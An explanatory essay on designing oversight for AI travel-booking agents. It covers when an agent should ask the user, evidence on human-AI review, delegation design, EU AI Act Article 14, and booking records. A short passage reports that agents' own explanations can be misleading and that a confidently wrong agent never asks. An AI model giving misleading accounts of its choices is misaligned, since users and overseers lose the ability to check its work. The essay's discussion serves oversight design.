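where P is the chance that its choice isn't the user's best flight and R is the average regret when it isn't. The chance that the user notices the mistake and reverses it in time is r, and k is the cost of reversing it. On the other side, c is the cost of the interruption and d is the expected cost of waiting for a reply. The rule assumes that the answer would settle the choice.

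Suppose the agent knows that an hour is worth between 20 and 58 dollars to the user. Booking B then risks at most 50 dollars of regret, and asking the user "A or B?" first removes that risk. But if all values in the range are equally likely, there is only a 26 per cent chance that A is better, and the average regret in those cases is 25 dollars, so the user's answer is worth about 6.50 dollars.

Two minutes of the user's time cost less than two dollars at any value in this range, so the agent should usually ask. It shouldn't ask if the question would interrupt an important meeting, or if waiting brings a one-in-ten chance of paying 100 dollars more. If the user can cancel for five dollars' worth of trouble and would notice half of the mistakes, the answer is worth only about 3.90 dollars. For someone who delegates a year of monthly bookings, one answer covers twelve trips and could be worth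 78 dollars. Booking for a family of four also multiplies the regret by four, but the question is no longer.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule of this kind in *Value of Information*. A language model simulates the user's answers to estimate the value of the information, and asks a question only if that value is greater than a fixed penalty per question. In one test, the agent had to predict from five of a user's past choices which of three new flights the user would prefer. Another test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, so that a good agent would put more effort into the diagnosis.

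The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned some of the alternatives separately for each condition. However, it did worse when the penalty for each question was very high. At the highest penalty in the combined test, the method scored −0.96 while an agent that never asked anything scored 0, so the method was still asking questions whose answers didn't make up for the penalty. The model may have overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues also apply the same penalty to every question, while a real user would probably find the fifth one more annoying than the first.

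#### Looking before asking

Sometimes the agent can find the answer in the person's calendar or emails. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search the records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The model assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, taking up their time with answering, and delay. An agent can keep searching after it has asked, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer before the person replies.

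Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the user's emails mention a deadline, and that each search would find it 60 per cent of the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8 per cent chance. As the chance of success falls, asking the user eventually becomes a better choice than searching again.

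An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the person can reply while it works. A travel agent could ask about any deadline while it is still collecting fares. When several agents are waiting for the same person, the best question to answer first depends on all the others. In 864 simulated cases, the average cost of the policy that Wang and colleagues propose was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. They assume that any answer an agent finds is correct, but an answer found in past bookings can be wrong.

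*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) prompts shopping agents to check the available information first and to ask only when they can't proceed otherwise. This works for a missing shoe size but less well for a trade-off, because the agent can always proceed by picking one of the options itself.

None of these rules protects a user from an agent that is confidently wrong, because such an agent sets P at zero and never asks. They also don't help when the agent fails to recognise what Wang calls a hard choice. A simple backstop is for the agent to ask before any non-refundable purchase above a certain price, however confident it is.

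### Does human review improve decisions?

Handing a choice back to the user helps only if the user chooses well. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Working together made results worse when the AI was better than the people, and improved them otherwise.

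When a model improves, people's decisions can improve too while falling further behind what the model would achieve alone. A wider gap therefore doesn't imply worse outcomes, although Wilson and colleagues suggest that better models may lead to them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in court decisions, describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm.

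#### Accepting too readily and overriding wrongly

In a psychiatry experiment that Barot describes, clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients. Those who saw a program's recommendations did about as well overall as those who saw none, but worse when the recommendation was wrong.

People may accept a wrong suggestion if rejecting it creates more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. A traveller has a similar reason to accept D if rejecting it means starting a new search. The agent should make rejection easy, for example by offering the next-best flight immediately.

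Other people reject good advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) examines whether people ignore AI advice because they care how others see them. Participants in the treatment group followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew its advice was 85 per cent accurate, but the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. Their overall accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, to 78.2 per cent.

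Some overrides improve the decision. *Man and machine* reports one study in which judges followed a risk tool 70 per cent of the time. Another study found that a subset of judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. A reviewer who has information that the program lacks has a good reason to overrule it.

This is the usual position of someone choosing their own flight. In most of these experiments, the correct answer didn't depend on what the reviewer wanted. Approving E would be a mistake whatever the traveller prefers, but choosing D over B isn't a mistake if they would rather have the six hours. The evidence on over-acceptance therefore applies mainly to facts about the options, which ordinary code can check, and less to the trade-off. The agent should use the user's attention for judging that trade-off.

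#### Whether the recommendation should come first

A recommendation can change how people decide even when it doesn't change how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who saw no recommendation required fairly strong evidence before saying yes. Those who saw recommendations said yes more readily, and the amount of evidence they required shifted over time, but their accuracy was the same. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed these differences.

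Barot compares five ways of combining a person and a program, and thinks the best ones for oversight let people form their own judgement before comparing it with the program's. People can be reluctant to change a decision they have already made, so this works best when they don't have a firm opinion. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly reports that combining separate human and AI judgements is more accurate than giving people AI advice.

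For an expensive or unusual trip, an agent could show B, C and D in random order, let the user pick, and only then reveal its own recommendation if it differs. If they disagree, the agent would have good reason to ask about a deadline. This process is probably not worth the extra time for a routine booking.

### Designing an agent for the cases people hand over

Often a person decides whether to delegate before seeing any options, and never reviews the result. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy et al., 2025) studies how to design an agent for this situation when neither the person nor the agent has all the relevant information. The person groups cases they can't tell apart into one category, and delegates either all the cases in a category or none. The agent also groups together the cases it can't tell apart.

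Their example is a grid of 16 equally likely cases. The correct action in each case is a number, such as the highest price the user should pay for an item. The person can see a case's row, and the agent can see its column. The loss is the squared difference between the chosen and correct actions, averaged over the row.

| What the person sees | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Signal 4 | Person's loss | General agent's loss | Specialised agent's loss |
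|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Situation 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| Situation 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| Situation 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |

The general agent chooses the average of each column, which is the best it can do if it has to handle everything. The person delegates situations 1, 2 and 4 but keeps situation 3, where they are always right. Their average joint loss is 54.5. The specialised agent ignores situation 3 when it calculates its averages, because the person will never delegate it, and this reduces the average joint loss to 5.3. If the specialised agent had to act alone in all four situations, its average loss would be 268, compared with 202 for the general agent. The best agent to delegate to can therefore perform worse than the general agent on a test that covers every case.

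Greenwood and colleagues apply this to flight booking. Suppose users never delegate business trips because the agent doesn't know their company's rules. The developer should then leave business trips out of the training data and make the agent better at personal travel. This may change which trips users delegate, so the developer may have to retrain the agent. The process eventually settles on an agent that was often good in simulations but isn't always the best possible one. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

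The model assumes that people know whether they or the agent would do better in each category. Ellis and Huang's participants were poor at judging which of two agents predicted them better, so real users may delegate the wrong trips. They may also put very different trips in one category. Someone who delegates "personal travel" hands over both a weekend away and the trip to a sister's wedding. Before accepting a task, an agent could reduce this problem by asking whether the user has to arrive by a certain time, to tell the two trips apart.

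### Overseers who redo the work

People who do review an agent's work may not know how. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored.

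Afterwards, the reviewers preferred to concentrate on the answers where a check mattered most, such as those that decided whether a student passed. They wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully, and have contact with other reviewers or the AI. When they designed their own interfaces on paper, two of the four groups left out a button to accept or reject each answer because it would lead people back to checking everything.

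The workshops show how people approached the task, but nobody tested whether the new designs would help them catch more errors. One participant wanted to start with the grades in which the AI was least confident, but this would miss mistakes the AI was confident about. Still, the findings suggest that someone who delegates a year of flights shouldn't have to approve each one separately. A report could start with the bookings where a different plausible value for an hour of the user's time would have led to a different flight and saved the user a lot. It could add a few others at random, in case the agent's range of plausible values is wrong.

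### The wish to keep the final say

Users may want to decide even when the agent would choose just as well. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) cites a Bain & Company survey in which many consumers said they used some AI help with shopping, but most said they wouldn't want an agent to complete a purchase on its own. Few people have tried this, so attitudes may change with experience.

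Bartholomew also describes a travel-booking study in which participants who were told that their choices were predictable deliberately chose trips that didn't match their stated preferences. An agent that tells a user "you will want B" could therefore push them towards D, then wrongly infer that their time has become more valuable. Presenting B as a suggestion and explaining the agent's assumptions would be safer.

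People can also enjoy choosing. Someone planning a holiday may like comparing flights and imagining the trip, in which case being asked is a benefit, and the agent should offer a shortlist even when it is fairly sure which option they would pick. The same person may not want to think about a monthly work trip, so the agent should let users set how much it involves them in each kind of trip.

### What Article 14 requires

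Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Barot explains that the overseers must be able to detect errors, depart from the system's output or stop the system, and must be aware of biases such as trusting it too much. The requirement covers uses that affect safety, health or fundamental rights, so it probably doesn't apply to an agent that books ordinary flights.

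It doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems either. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026).

Wilson and colleagues argue that the law still doesn't make clear what effective oversight involves. They also point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person who has no real influence. The SCHUFA ruling limits that tactic, because the court looked at what the bank employees actually did.

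Developers of booking agents could apply the same test voluntarily by measuring how often users depart from a recommendation. If users always accept it, the agent may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers with cases known to be wrong. In a trial, a developer could recommend E to some participants and count how many notice that B is better.

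### What the agent should show and record

The evidence supports a short record for every booking. This example is for a user whose agent booked B within agreed limits.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumed trade-off | An hour is worth about 40 dollars, based on two answers in March |
| What would change the choice | A is better below 30 dollars an hour, D above 58, and C if the trip must take less than 14 hours |
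| Real alternative | D costs 350 dollars more and saves six hours |
| Excluded | E, because B is cheaper and shorter; United flights, because the agent can't book them |
| Who chose | The agent, within limits of 600 dollars and 16 hours |
| Cancellation | Free until noon tomorrow |
| Next question | 1 November, or before any business trip |

The agent should state the trade-off in dollars per hour, because people have trouble interpreting abstract weights. It should also show what would change the choice, since users may otherwise confirm whatever figure is on the screen. Including C may prompt a user who has a deadline to mention it.

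The alternative has to be a flight that some users would prefer, because showing E beside B would make B look good without offering a choice. Such comparisons helped people judge a robot's plans in Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment, and asking for a neutral comparison table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations in Maier and colleagues' tests. Neither result shows that people will read such a comparison on every booking, which is another reason to show only one alternative.

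Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that agents' own explanations can be misleading, so ordinary code should produce the list of excluded flights. The list can't include flights the agent never found, so the record should name the sites the agent searched.

Recording whether the user or the agent made each choice prevents the agent from treating its own decisions as evidence of the user's preferences. If it books B twelve times without asking, those bookings are not new evidence that the user prefers B. The record should also include any shortlist the user saw, to show which flights they were choosing from.

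How soon the agent asks again should depend on how fast the user's preferences are likely to change. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each month that the value the user places on an hour has risen from 40 to 70 dollars, which would make booking B a 70-dollar mistake. After eight months, the chance of a change is almost 8 per cent, and the expected regret on the next trip is about 5.40 dollars. If an interruption costs the user five dollars, eight months is a reasonable time to wait before asking again. A new job or a new baby is a reason to ask sooner.
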